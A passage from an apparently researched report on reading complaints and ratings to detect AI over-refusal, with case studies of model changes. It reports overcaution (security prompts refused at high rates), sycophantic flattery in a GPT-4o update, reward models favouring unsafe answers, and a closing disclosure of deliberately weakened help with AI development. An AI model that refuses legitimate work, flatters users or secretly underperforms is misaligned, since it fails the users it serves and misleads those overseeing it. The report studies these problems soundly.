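It also could not show that the vaccine was the cause. Young men get myocarditis more often than most people even without a vaccine, so they might be over-represented in reports even if the vaccine were harmless. Establishing the cause took comparisons with the normal rate of the disease and studies of health records. *Risk of Myocarditis and Pericarditis among Young Adults following mRNA COVID-19 Vaccinations* cites the health-record studies as independent evidence of a raised risk in young men. An AI company has the same problem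 with reports that a chatbot made someone psychotic, since some groups are more prone to psychosis anyway, but not with over-refusals, because only a safeguard can cause them.

### Mortgage refusals

The second experiment is a harder test, because many of the reports were misleading. The researchers took 2019 data on about 183,000 mortgage applicants at three large US lenders and divided the applicants into 115 groups by race, sex and age. Journalists at The Markup had already found racial disparities in loan approvals that applicants' finances did not explain. A lender caused harm, as the experiment defined it, if it refused an applicant whose debts were low relative to income.

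Nobody had actually reported these refusals, so the researchers simulated three patterns of complaint. In the most helpful one, 90% of refused applicants with healthy finances complained, but only 10% of those in the worst financial position did. In the least helpful one, they reversed the percentages. The table gives the betting test's average results over 100 random orders:

| Who complains | Highest b of any group | Reports needed, β = 1.2 | True relative risk of first group flagged | Reports needed, β = 1.8 | True relative risk of first group flagged |
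|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly applicants with healthy finances | 1.4 | 638 | 1.70 | 16,425 | 1.98 |
| Everyone refused a loan | 2.3 | 519 | 1.65 | 9,977 | 1.89 |
| Mostly applicants with poor finances | 2.7 | 403 | 1.65 | 4,629 | 1.76 |

The least reliable complaints raised the alarm soonest, so a company shouldn't treat a quick alarm as a sign of serious harm.

The flagged groups had also suffered much more harm than the theorem guarantees. With β at 1.8 and b at 2.7, the guaranteed relative risk is 0.67, which is no evidence of a disparity, but the true average was 1.76. The guarantee is low because it covers the worst case, where the flagged group is also the one that over-reports most. In this data, the lenders probably refused the same groups more often whether their finances were good or bad, so even misdirected complaints helped identify the right groups. An AI company can't assume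 that its own complaints will follow this pattern.

### Do safeguards block security researchers more often?

Suppose that security researchers make up 2% of a company's 10 million users and send 100 of its 1,000 complaints about wrongful blocks. They send 10% of the complaints, five times their share. Suppose also that the safeguard has wrongly blocked 100,000 users, so that on average there is 1 complaint for every 100 wrongful blocks. The company's inbox would look the same in each of these cases:

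| Researchers wrongly blocked | Complaints per 100 of them | Readiness to complain, relative to average | True rate of wrongful blocks, relative to average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 5 | 5 | 1.0 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 1 | 5.0 |

If the company knows that researchers complain at most twice as readily as the average user, their rate of wrongful blocks is at least 2.5 times the average. If they may complain up to five times as readily, the lower bound falls to 1, and the complaints are no evidence that the safeguard wrongly blocks them more often than the average user. If they may complain up to ten times as readily, the safeguard might wrongly block them half as often as the average user.

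Some independent evidence suggests that safeguards treat security work worse. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,390 prompts from a contest in which students defend computer systems against professional attackers. All the prompts were legitimate, but three AI models refused 12.2% of them. They refused 30.5% of prompts containing terms such as "exploit" or "payload" and 11.2% of the rest, a ratio of 2.72. That ratio can't replace the missing relative risk, because it compares security prompts with each other, not with everyone else's requests. The models also date from 2024, so current safeguards may behave differently.

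Researchers may also have good reason to complain more readily, because a block harms them more. *Understanding Human and Interface Design Factors in Canadian Cybercrime Reporting* (2026) describes a survey in which each additional point of perceived severity multiplied the odds that someone would report an incident by 2.59. A refusal in the middle of an attack does more harm than a refusal to write a joke. Dividing by b removes this difference, which is correct for estimating how often the safeguard goes wrong. But the company must account for the harm when it decides what to do, because a needless refusal with a high C_r justifies a looser threshold.

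The result also depends on whether the company compares complaints with users or with requests. If researchers are 2% of users, send 8% of requests and file 10% of complaints, their share of complaints is 5 times their share of users but only 1.25 times their share of requests. Both ratios are correct, but the first partly reflects how much researchers use the product. To find out whether the classifier is worse at judging their requests, the company should use the second.

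The comparison must also identify researchers the same way among complainants and users. People often mention their profession when they complain about a block, but few have a reason to mention it when they open an account. If researchers are 4% of users but only half of them show up in the account data, their share of complainants will appear to be 5 times their share of users when it is actually 2.5 times.

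### Ways to estimate b

Reports alone can't determine b, because every row of the table above is consistent with the same complaints. Drug and vaccine monitoring has the same problem. In the Undark interview, the biostatistician Jeffrey Morris recommends studying how under-reporting differs between types of event, so that the people who evaluate signals can account for it.

The most direct way to estimate b is to audit a sample of blocked requests, separately for researchers and for users in general. Suppose 20 of 1,000 wrongly blocked researchers had complained, compared with 200 of 20,000 wrongly blocked users. The estimate of b is 2, but chance alone leaves a range from about 1.3 to 3.2, so a complaint ratio of 5 could mean a relative risk anywhere from about 1.6 to 4. The audit also measures the relative risk directly, but audits are slow and expensive, so the company could use the value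 of b from one audit to interpret complaints until the next.

A cheaper method is to use an event that affects everyone equally. If an outage cuts off all users for an hour, differences in how many complain reflect how readily people complain, not how exposed they were. Experiments can also expose everyone equally. *Ingroup bias is prevalent in user reports of hate and abuse online* (Enock, Margetts and Bright, 2025) found that people were 17% to 63% more likely to flag abuse when it targeted their own group. A company would still have to assume that people who are quick to complain about an outage are equally quick to complain about a refusal.

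Reports about other problems can serve as a rough control. *Safety Monitoring of COVID-19 Vaccine Booster Doses Among Adults* found that women accounted for 66% of all reports to VAERS about booster doses, but that 26 of the 37 confirmed myocarditis cases were in men. A general eagerness to report can hardly explain why men had more of the myocarditis cases. Similarly, if security researchers send 10% of complaints about blocks but only 2% of complaints about billing, a general habit of complaining probably doesn't explain the difference.

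This control can mislead if the other problems don't affect the groups equally. In 2025, older women reported to VAERS at nearly twice the rate of men, according to *Factors associated with serious adverse event following immunization*. *The intersection of biological sex and gender in adverse events* reports a gap at least as large in a study that asked every participant about side effects. In that study, older women described a side effect after 32% of flu vaccinations and older men after 14%. Women's higher reporting rate in VAERS may therefore reflect more side effects rather than more willingness to report them, though the comparison is loose because VAERS covers all vaccines. An AI company could likewise ask a random sample of blocked users whether the block was a mistake, then compare each group's answers with its complaints.

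*Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (2022) uses duplicate reports to separate the rate at which city residents report incidents from the number of incidents. When several residents report the same fallen tree, the duplicates show how quickly people in that neighborhood report a problem that is known to exist. Most AI refusals affect only one person, so they have no duplicates, but the method might work for a fault that many users encounter, such as a filter that blocks anyone who pastes in a particular security bulletin.

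The effort is probably worthwhile. *A Bayesian Spatial Model to Correct Under-Reporting in Urban Crowdsourcing* (2023) simulated neighborhoods that differed in how readily they reported incidents. A method that allowed for those differences identified the true incidents significantly better than one that assumed a single reporting rate. Whatever method the company uses, it should repeat the estimate after major publicity, because a viral post among security researchers can raise their b within days.

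### What a flag leaves open

The error guarantee assumes that reports arrive independently. The researchers say that other statistical models could relax this assumption, but the basic test can easily give a misleading result. With 29 groups and β at 2, the company would flag security researchers if they filed all of the first ten complaints, even if all ten belonged to the same group chat.

The company also has to choose its groups before it looks at the complaints. If it makes security researchers a group only after noticing a wave of messages from them, it is testing the pattern on the same messages that suggested it. And the test can't flag a very large group. If programmers make up 60% of users, their share of complaints can't be more than 1.67 times their share of users, even if they send every complaint.

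Relative risk also does not show whether the average rate is acceptable. If researchers are wrongly blocked at 2.5 times the average rate, that could mean 1 in 40,000 of their requests or 1 in 8. If a safeguard blocked half of every group's harmless requests, the test would not flag any group.

Even a real disparity doesn't prove that the safeguard is badly set. Requests about malware carry a higher risk of harm than most, so security researchers would face more over-refusals than other users even under the best possible policy. To find out whether their over-refusal rate is too high, the company has to revisit its estimates of p, C_r and C_h for their requests.

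The researchers ask how far people's incentives would affect a reporting database. If users learn that a flagged group gets a looser safeguard, every organized group has a reason to complain more, so the company's use of the test raises b. An estimate of b from before the policy would then be too low, and the company would mistake the extra complaints for a higher rate of wrongful blocks.

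## Ratings, votes and experiments on whose voice dominates

Security researchers may complain about refusals more readily than other users, but nobody seems to have measured the difference. Studies have measured such differences among people who report fallen trees, floods and fraud, which gives some idea of how unrepresentative a company's complaints might be. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of a model's answers may also be unrepresentative, because only some users give them.

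### Fallen trees and flooded streets

New Yorkers report problems in their streets to a city service called 311. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* used 223,416 requests about street trees to estimate how quickly people in different neighborhoods report a problem. The researchers counted the further reports of each problem that arrived between the first report and an inspection, and divided by the time that had passed:

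reporting rate = further reports / days observed.

Suppose ten damaged trees in a neighborhood each wait 20 days for an inspector after the first report, and residents send ten more reports about them in that time. That is ten reports over a combined 200 days of waiting, or one report per tree every 20 days, so a damaged tree in that neighborhood probably stands for about 20 days before anyone reports it. If residents had sent 20 more reports instead of ten, the estimated wait would be ten days.

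By this method, a typical dangerous tree went unreported for 2.2 days in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens. For illegal damage to a tree, the delays were 15.9 and 30.7 days. Some neighborhoods reported problems three times as fast as others, and the faster ones tended to have higher incomes, more college graduates and more white residents. Counting reports would not have revealed this, because neighborhoods that reported quickly had slightly fewer reported problems per tree.

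*A Bayesian Spatial Model to Correct Under-Reporting in Urban Crowdsourcing* used a different clue: floods spread. If a district reports no flooding after a storm but all the districts around it do, it probably flooded too. From three storms in New York, the researchers estimated that white residents' reporting rate was 24% higher than Black residents', 18% higher than Hispanic residents' and 12% higher than Asian residents'. These percentages are less certain than they look, because for Hurricane Ida, a version of the model that assumed the same reporting rate everywhere predicted which districts would report later about as well as one that let the rate vary.

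*Equity in 311 Reporting* (2017) compared buildings in similar physical condition and found the same pattern. Neighborhoods that reported less than expected had lower rents and incomes, and more residents who spoke limited English.

Most of these gaps are smaller than the fivefold difference that would make security researchers' complaints uninformative in the earlier example. But a neighborhood contains many kinds of people, whose habits partly average out, so a profession that depends on the product could differ from other users by much more.

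### Fraud victims who complain

Complaints are easier to interpret when researchers have a list of everyone who was harmed. *Whose Voice Do We Hear in the Marketplace?* (Raval, 2018) uses such lists, taken from company customer records in nine fraud cases, to compare where victims lived with where complaints came from. There were 0.35 complaints per 1,000 victims in a case with more than 12 million victims, who lost about $40 to $90 each, and 144 per 1,000 in a case where the average loss was about $2,800.

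The complaint rate also depended on where victims lived. With other characteristics of the area held constant, complaints per victim fell by 61% as the share of Black residents rose from 0% to 100%, and by 43% for the same rise in the share of Hispanic residents. The first effect was statistically significant in six of the nine cases and the second in five. Both effects are for zip codes, so they don't directly show how individuals behave.

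The gap doesn't seem to arise because victims in these areas don't know where to complain, since it was there even when people had lost thousands of dollars and had every reason to find out. Distrust of government doesn't explain it well either, because complaints to the Better Business Bureaus, which are private, showed a similar pattern. Raval suspects a broader lack of social trust. If that is right, making a complaint form easier to use may bring in more complaints without making them more representative.

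The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) takes complaints about US lenders and other financial companies. Its *Consumer complaints throughout the credit life cycle, by demographic characteristics* (2021) found that the areas with the highest share of Black residents sent the most complaints per resident. This is compatible with Raval's finding, which is about complaints per victim. If fraud is three times as common in one area as in another, and victims there are 61% less likely to complain, the first area sends only 3 × 0.39 ≈ 1.2 times as many complaints per resident.

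Raval's national estimates are similar. Complaint rates were only slightly higher in heavily Black areas than in areas with few Black residents, but after Raval weighted the complaints to correct for differences in willingness to complain, the implied rate of victimization was more than three times as high.

The people who complain also vary with the subject and with the organization that receives the complaint. The CFPB found that residents of areas with the highest share of white residents complained about new loans at more than twice the rate of those in areas with the highest share of Black residents, perhaps because more people in the whiter areas were taking out loans. Raval analyzed millions of complaints and found that the CFPB received them at much higher rates from Black and college-educated areas than the FTC or the Better Business Bureaus did. An AI company that reads only its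 support inbox may therefore hear from different people than one that reads social media.

### Who rates chatbot answers

Pressing a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button takes far less effort than writing a complaint, but most people don't do it. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) followed 372 users of a chat assistant for programmers for nine weeks. They rated about 0.6% of its answers, and 2% of their roughly 6,300 conversations contained a rating.

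Participation was much higher for BlenderBot 3, a research chatbot open to the public. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) reports that 31% of users gave at least one rating and that 19% of conversations contained one. These users had agreed to share their conversations for research, so they may have been unusually willing to help. A company can't assume that its own users will behave like either group.

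People often give feedback in words rather than clicks, for example by telling the model that it misunderstood. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) found such comments in 454 of 1,000 conversations in one public collection and 485 of 1,000 in another. Analyzing what people write gives a company feedback from many more users than counting clicks does. But both samples contained only conversations in which the user wrote more than once, so this method misses people who leave after their first request is refused.

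The best-known public source of ratings is LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors ask a question, read answers from two models and vote for the one they prefer. According to *Chatbot Arena* (2024), more than 90,000 users cast about 240,000 votes between April 2023 and January 2024. English accounted for 77% of the conversations and Chinese for 5%, while no other language reached 2%. Voting surged when the site added new models. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) describes a sample of 16,038 votes from the same site in which 55% of the questions were in English, while Chinese and Russian each made up 11%. The researchers chose that sample to balance the models, so it doesn't show how the language mix of the whole site had changed.

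Both sets of figures average slightly under three votes per person, but an average can hide a few very active voters. If 5% of the voters cast 20 votes each, they would account for more than a third of the total. In the study of AI scribes, one doctor wrote almost a third of the comments. The figures also don't include the voters' occupations, which matter a great deal for a safeguard that may block nurses or security researchers.

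A company can partly correct for uneven participation by weighting each group's ratings by its share of users. Suppose professionals are 10% of users but submit half the ratings of a new safeguard. If 80% of their ratings are negative, compared with 30% of everyone else's, then 55% of all ratings are negative. Weighting lowers that figure to 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 30% = 35%.

The weighted figure is better, but it is still reliable only if the people who rated resemble others in their group who didn't. The studies of trees and fraud could test who was missing because they had evidence of the problems themselves, such as duplicate reports or lists of victims. Votes and ratings show only what participants preferred. To learn how representative those participants are, a company has to compare them with the users who stayed silent.

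### Arena votes against refusals

Even a representative set of users might prefer answers that harm other people. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) looked for the preferences hidden in seven collections of votes and ratings. They converted each answer in a pair into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then subtracted one list from the other. They trained a small neural network to describe these differences with 32 features, about four of which applied to any one pair. They then used a language model to put each feature into words and a statistical model to estimate how much the feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen, holding answer length constant.

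The table gives some of the results:

| Collection | Feature of the answer | Change in chance of winning, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | Avoids sexual descriptions or roleplay | −14 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
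| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| PRISM | Asserts a definite opinion instead of staying neutral | −8 |

In HH-RLHF, a set of ratings that Anthropic collected to train its models, raters preferred a refusal when a request was violent or illegal. On LMArena, voters disliked refusals more than any other response trait that Movva and colleagues identified. A company would learn very different lessons about refusals depending on which of the two collections it trained on.

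When Movva and colleagues examined the pairs in which the feature was strongest, they found models correctly refusing toxic requests while the competing models often produced unsafe content. Voters overwhelmingly chose the unsafe answer. But the 31-point penalty covers all refusals, so it probably reflects both a wish for harmful content and justified annoyance at needless refusals.

Votes can also mislead readers about raters' motives. In another collection, answers that mentioned environmental sustainability were 34 points less likely to win, although three-quarters of the raters described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. After reading the examples, the researchers concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to the questions.

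These votes can affect a safeguard through training. Developers often use them to build a reward model, which predicts which answer people will prefer, and then train a chatbot to score well on it. Movva and colleagues trained a small reward model on the LMArena votes and tested whether it could pick out the right answer to safety questions. It did so 8.9% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, so it had learned to favor unsafe answers. They then reversed the votes in the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest and retrained the model. Its safety score rose to 46.2%, with no clear loss in other areas such as mathematics.

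That is a large improvement from changing a small number of votes, although the model still got more than half of the safety questions wrong. Reversing votes also replaces the voters' judgment with the researchers'. This is easy to defend when the voter wanted toxic content, but it would be a mistake if the model had refused a harmless medical question, so a company that relabels votes should have someone review them first.

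The same votes determine LMArena's public ranking of models. When Movva and colleagues recalculated the scores with votes reversed, 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points, enough to raise its chance of winning an even match to about 66%. Developers competing for a high rank therefore have a reason to make their models refuse less, even if none of their customers have complained.

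### Flattery and loss of judgment

Refusals annoy people immediately, while some harmful answers are pleasant to read. In *Who's in Charge?*, Anthropic's study of 1.5 million conversations, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) also analyzed more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated. They looked for conversations that could leave someone with false beliefs, or in which the user let the model make a moral judgment or personal decision for them. For example, a user might ask Claude to decide whether a partner was abusive, or send a partner messages exactly as Claude wrote them.

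Interactions with a moderate or severe risk of this kind received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, for all three types of risk and in every subject area. The share was also above average when users appeared to have adopted a false belief because of the conversation, but well below average when users had acted on Claude's judgment or words in a way that didn't reflect their own values.

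The last result is weak evidence that users recognize harm once it happens, because the researchers identified many of these cases by signs of regret, such as a user writing "it wasn't me" about a message Claude had drafted. Users who express regret in a conversation tend to rate it badly. People who still believe something false have nothing to regret yet, so the company can't learn about the harm from their ratings.

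Sharma and colleagues couldn't tell whether the same users would have preferred a less risky answer, because each user saw only one. Controlled experiments are better suited to that question. In two experiments described in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people discussed a personal conflict with a model that flattered them or one that didn't. Those who used the flattering model rated its answers more highly, trusted it more and were more likely to say they would use it again. They were also less willing to repair the conflict, perhaps partly because the flattering answers mentioned the other person less often.

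The other person in the conflict never got to rate the answer. A company that asked only the participants would have concluded that the flattering model was better. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o drew complaints because its flattery was so obvious, but a milder version might have drawn praise.

Some developers train directly on such reactions. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) proposes using the heart emojis that users attach to answers, partly because they correlate with longer-term measures such as whether users come back. But people in the flattery experiments were also more willing to come back to the model that flattered them, so this correlation can't rule out that the hearts reward flattery. A company would have to test the hearts against something other than popularity, such as whether users later regretted following the advice.

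Training doesn't always amplify what raters like. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt Claude into taking over a user's judgment, generated 32 answers to each and used the reward model to choose among them. The chosen answers were about as likely to take over the user's judgment as answers picked at random. So the reward model had not learned the raters' preference for such answers, but it didn't counteract that preference either.

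Trends in ratings are also hard to interpret. In the study, risky conversations became a larger share of rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers suggest that as models made fewer basic mistakes, fewer people may have rated conversations to point them out. The risky share would then rise even if the number of risky conversations stayed the same, just as fixing one fault raises the share of every other kind of complaint.

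### The wording of a refusal

The number of complaints about a safeguard may also depend on how politely the chatbot refuses. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 480 people in the US each ask chatbots eight questions while imagining a particular motive. Half of the motives were innocent and half harmful. For instance, a participant might ask for classic jokes as a humorist compiling a book, or as someone who wanted to offend people.

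The chatbot answered fully, refused flatly, refused and gave a reason, offered information on a safer topic, or gave a vague, general answer without saying that it was holding anything back. The researchers call this last response partial compliance. After each response, participants rated how helpful it was, how frustrated they felt and whether they would use the chatbot again, among other things.

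People liked full answers best, even when imagining a harmful motive, and flat refusals least. Partial compliance reduced positive ratings by less than half as much as flat refusal did. Refusals that gave a reason fell between the two and rated best on transparency.

The comparison between flat and explained refusals is the most useful one for interpreting complaints. Neither gives the user any of the requested content, so the difference in ratings comes from how the request is refused, not from what the safeguard blocks. Partial compliance also gives the user some information, and it may reduce complaints by hiding over-refusals from users.

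Zheng and colleagues measured reactions, not complaints, but a company could measure the effect on complaints directly. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that it randomly shows a flat refusal for 50,000 blocked requests and an explained refusal for another 50,000. Users send 500 complaints about the flat refusals and 350 about the explained ones. The same classifier blocked both groups and assignment was random, so the share of harmless requests should be almost equal in each. The explanation therefore reduced complaints by 30%, with a 95% range of about 20% to 39%, without reducing mistaken blocks.

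Fewer complaints may still mean users are better off. If the explanation helps a nurse rephrase a question and get an answer, it does lower the cost of the refusal, C_r. To find out, the company should check whether people who saw the explanation were more likely to get what they needed afterward.

Participants who imagined a harmful motive reacted even worse to being refused than those who imagined an innocent one. They were role-playing, and the researchers couldn't check how well they kept to their roles. But if real users behave the same way, frustration is poor evidence that a refusal was wrong. This matters more for ratings than for written complaints, because people whom the safeguard rightly stopped risk less by pressing thumbs-down than by writing to the company.

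### What users get right

Ratings are still worth using because they often identify real faults. *BlenderBot 3* (2022) reports that paid reviewers who checked users' ratings agreed with 79% of the dislikes and 70% of the likes. In later data from the same chatbot, reviewers judged 82.5% of unrated answers good. The two sets of reviews may have used different standards, but together they suggest that a dislike is strong evidence of a bad answer, while a like adds little evidence of a good one. Companies may therefore learn more from dislikes than from an overall approval score.

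Users can also be about as reliable as experts. *VisionArena* (2024), a study of users' votes between pairs of answers to questions about images, had PhD students judge some of the same pairs. Leaving out ties, users agreed with the students 72% of the time, and the students agreed with one another 77% of the time. The comparison covered only 100 pairs, so the five-point difference could easily be chance. It also didn't test safety, and users who can tell whether a model described a photograph correctly may still be poor judges of whether an answer could hurt someone else.

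People usually know more than a company does about what they need. Someone who asks Claude to draft a difficult message may have already thought it through and only want help with the wording. Sharma and colleagues accept that deferring to others isn't necessarily harmful, and that their results may reflect a lasting human wish to do it. Their classifiers also made mistakes. One meant to find users who treated Claude as a master also flagged some who had told Claude to call *them* master. A company that overruled its users whenever a classifier flagged their judgment as compromised would substitute its own judgment for theirs, which is what Sharma and colleagues warn against.

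Paid raters and safety staff have biases too. The HH-RLHF raters marked down answers that expressed uncertainty, which could teach a model to sound more confident than it should. Safety staff spend much of their time studying attacks and, like drug regulators, probably face more blame for allowing harm than for needless refusals. This may lead them to overestimate p, the probability that a request leads to harm, just as frustrated users may underestimate it.

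Asking both groups about the same blocked requests would show where they disagree, but the company should not tell them beforehand how the model responded. Zheng and colleagues found that participants' views of what was ethically appropriate depended strongly on the chatbot's response, even after accounting for the motive behind the request. People who have just seen a model refuse may judge the refusal instead of deciding whether the request was dangerous.

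## Cases in which companies changed models after complaints

Training on ratings can produce a model that flatters its users, as seems to have happened with OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. OpenAI and Anthropic have since changed other models after complaints. Most of what outsiders know about these episodes comes from the two companies, which decided what to measure and what to publish.

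### GPT-4o's flattering update

The update reached all ChatGPT users on April 25. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. AI researchers call this behavior sycophancy.

The likely cause was how OpenAI trained the model. OpenAI trains its models to score well on several reward signals. One might measure whether an answer is correct and another whether people like it, and the developers decide how much each counts. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

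User ratings can push a model toward flattery even if they count for much less than half of the total score. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an honest answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.4 on expected ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If ratings make up 20% of the total score, the honest answer wins by 0.72 to 0.66. If they make up 40%, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.64. Two changes that each moved 20% of the total weight to ratings could therefore look harmless separately but together make the model flatter users. OpenAI found that each of its changes had looked beneficial individually, but those changes also involved memory and fresher data, so they probably interacted in more complicated ways than this example shows.

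The update generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests before release, but none tracked sycophancy, and the safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users. OpenAI also gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test, and their ratings and behavior suggested that they liked it. Some expert testers who tried the model thought it "felt" slightly off, but they did not name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI released the update because of the good results with users, and later called this the wrong decision.

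An A/B test can give a good result for a bad update because it measures an average. Suppose that in every 100 rated conversations, flattery turns five thumbs-down into thumbs-up, while in one other the model encourages something reckless and a thumbs-up becomes a thumbs-down. Approval rises by four points. In a product as large as ChatGPT, one such conversation in 100 would mean many reckless decisions. The result would look even better if the reckless user enjoyed the encouragement, as participants in the flattery experiments did.

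After the release, OpenAI watched usage, internal signals and user feedback over the weekend, and concluded by Sunday that the model was not behaving as it should. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

So user feedback, a suspected cause of the problem, also helped reveal it. A thumbs-up rates a single answer, and the person giving it may have nothing to compare that answer with. After the release, however, people could compare the model with the one they had used a week earlier and show each other the worst examples.

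OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy in future and to block launches over behavioral problems even when A/B test results look good. It also planned to let interested users try some models and comment on them before release. Such volunteers are no more representative than people who press rating buttons, but they can explain what bothers them instead of only giving a thumbs-down.

It is still uncertain how much the ratings contributed. OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment and did not include the A/B results or the weights of the reward signals. Restoring the old version reversed all the changes at once, so the success of the rollback doesn't show which of them caused the problem. Retraining the model without the ratings signal and comparing the two versions would have been a better test. OpenAI also didn't say how much public complaints influenced the rollback compared with its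 own monitoring.

### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. The removal set off the surge of Reddit complaints that Dai and colleagues recorded. OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers, then retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026.

The protests were good evidence that some people had lost something they valued, but they did little to show whether OpenAI should keep the model. People may miss a chatbot because it helped them through a bad time or because it agreed with everything they said, and a post with only the words "bring it back" doesn't show which.

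The suddenness of the change may also have caused some of the distress. One person had complained to the Federal Trade Commission about how sudden it was. A company could respond to this complaint by giving several months' notice and a way to export old conversations, without committing to run the model forever. Restoring the model for subscribers helped the people who were willing and able to pay, who weren't necessarily those who had suffered most.

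Counting how many people still choose the old model doesn't settle such disputes. The count depends on whether people can find the model in a menu and whether they have to pay for it, so a low share is partly the result of the company's own choices. A low share can also be a large number of people, since one in 1,000 of ChatGPT's roughly 700 million weekly users at the time would be 700,000. Counting also gives equal weight to someone who mildly prefers the old model's jokes and someone who would be seriously distressed to lose it.

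### Fewer refusals in GPT-5.3 Instant

On March 3, 2026, OpenAI replaced GPT-5.2 Instant, the model most ChatGPT users talked to, with GPT-5.3 Instant. Users had complained that the old model sometimes refused questions it could have answered safely and often sounded preachy. OpenAI says in *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) that the new model refuses less and moralizes less before it answers.

One of its examples is a request for help calculating the path of an arrow shot over a very long distance. The old model first explained at length that it could not help anyone hit a real target, then asked whether the question was for a game, a story, a physics lesson or real archery. The new model asked about the bow and the distance. Few people would defend the old answer, since the chance of harm was tiny and any physics textbook has the formula.

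OpenAI published safety scores for the new model on the same day, in OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026). They come from test conversations modeled on difficult cases in real use. The table gives the percentage of conversations in which the model did not produce content that OpenAI's policies forbid:

| Subject of the test | GPT-5.1 Instant | GPT-5.2 Instant | GPT-5.3 Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
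| Sexual content | 93.0 | 92.6 | 86.6 |
| Self-harm | 87.4 | 92.3 | 89.5 |
| Graphic violence | 88.9 | 85.2 | 78.1 |
| Violent crime | 96.2 | 96.5 | 92.6 |
| Nonviolent crime | 65.6 | 83.2 | 92.1 |
| Hate | 95.9 | 85.1 | 86.8 |
| Extremism | 100.0 | 97.9 | 98.1 |
| Biology | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

OpenAI acknowledges that the new model did worse than its predecessor on sexual content, where the failure rate rose from 7.4% to 13.4%, and on self-harm, where it rose from 7.7% to 10.5%. Performance fell more on graphic violence than on either of these, but OpenAI says that this drop and the one for violent crime have low statistical significance. Readers can't check that claim because the card doesn't give the number of test conversations or any margins of error.

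OpenAI also says that on average the new model did better than GPT-5.1 Instant and worse than GPT-5.2 Instant. A simple average of the eight scores puts it slightly below both, at 90.5 compared with 90.9 and 91.6. Its average is higher than GPT-5.1 Instant's only when three more tests are included, in which a simulated user has a long conversation with the model about mental health, emotional reliance or self-harm. On emotional reliance it did better than either predecessor. An average over such different subjects isn't very meaningful, since a company can raise it by adding tests that its model passes.

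These failure rates do not apply to ordinary conversations, because OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models did not handle well. ChatGPT also has separate safeguards against sexual content, which may block some of the answers that the model would otherwise give.

When OpenAI tried the new model with real users, it did not observe more bad answers about self-harm, but the test may have been too small to detect a difference. Suppose each model handles 1 million conversations, 1,000 of them about self-harm, and the old model answers 10 of those badly. If the new model fails 36% more often, as it did on the hard tests, it will give about 14 bad answers, a difference that chance could easily produce. OpenAI did not report how large the test with real users was, and said it would investigate why its results differed from those of the hard tests.

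The reduction in refusals may have caused the lower scores, since a model that declines less often has more opportunities to say something it shouldn't. But OpenAI also changed other things at the same time, including how the model uses web searches and how it sounds, and it did not publish a comparison in which only the refusals differed. One would expect a generally more permissive model to do worse on nonviolent crime, but failures there fell by more than half.

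The results on a separate set of health conversations were also mixed. The new model was better at asking for missing information and at expressing uncertainty when the answer was uncertain. Its score for handling emergencies fell by 10 points, especially for judging when to ask for more information before sending someone to get help. A user who complains about unnecessary caveats would probably not notice the decline until an emergency.

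The benefit is even harder to judge than the cost, because OpenAI gave no figure for how much unnecessary refusals had fallen. It could have produced one, as it did for factual errors. It tested the new model on past conversations in which users had reported a factual mistake, and the model made 22.5% fewer errors with web access and 9.6% fewer without it. Complaints about refusals could supply a similar test set, once reviewers removed the requests that deserved a refusal. This set would overrepresent the kinds of refusal that people report, but it would at least show whether the company had fixed what they complained about.

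### Hidden limits in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with safeguards it knew were too strict. When a classifier flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the older model Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the user saw a notice. Anthropic said that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. It warned that the safeguards would catch some harmless requests, and promised to reduce these mistakes as quickly as it could.

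The first big protest was about a safeguard that users could not see. A paragraph in Fable 5's 319-page system card disclosed that the model would give deliberately weakened help with advanced AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the passage, which lists ways to weaken the help, including altering the user's prompt and adjusting the model's internal activity.

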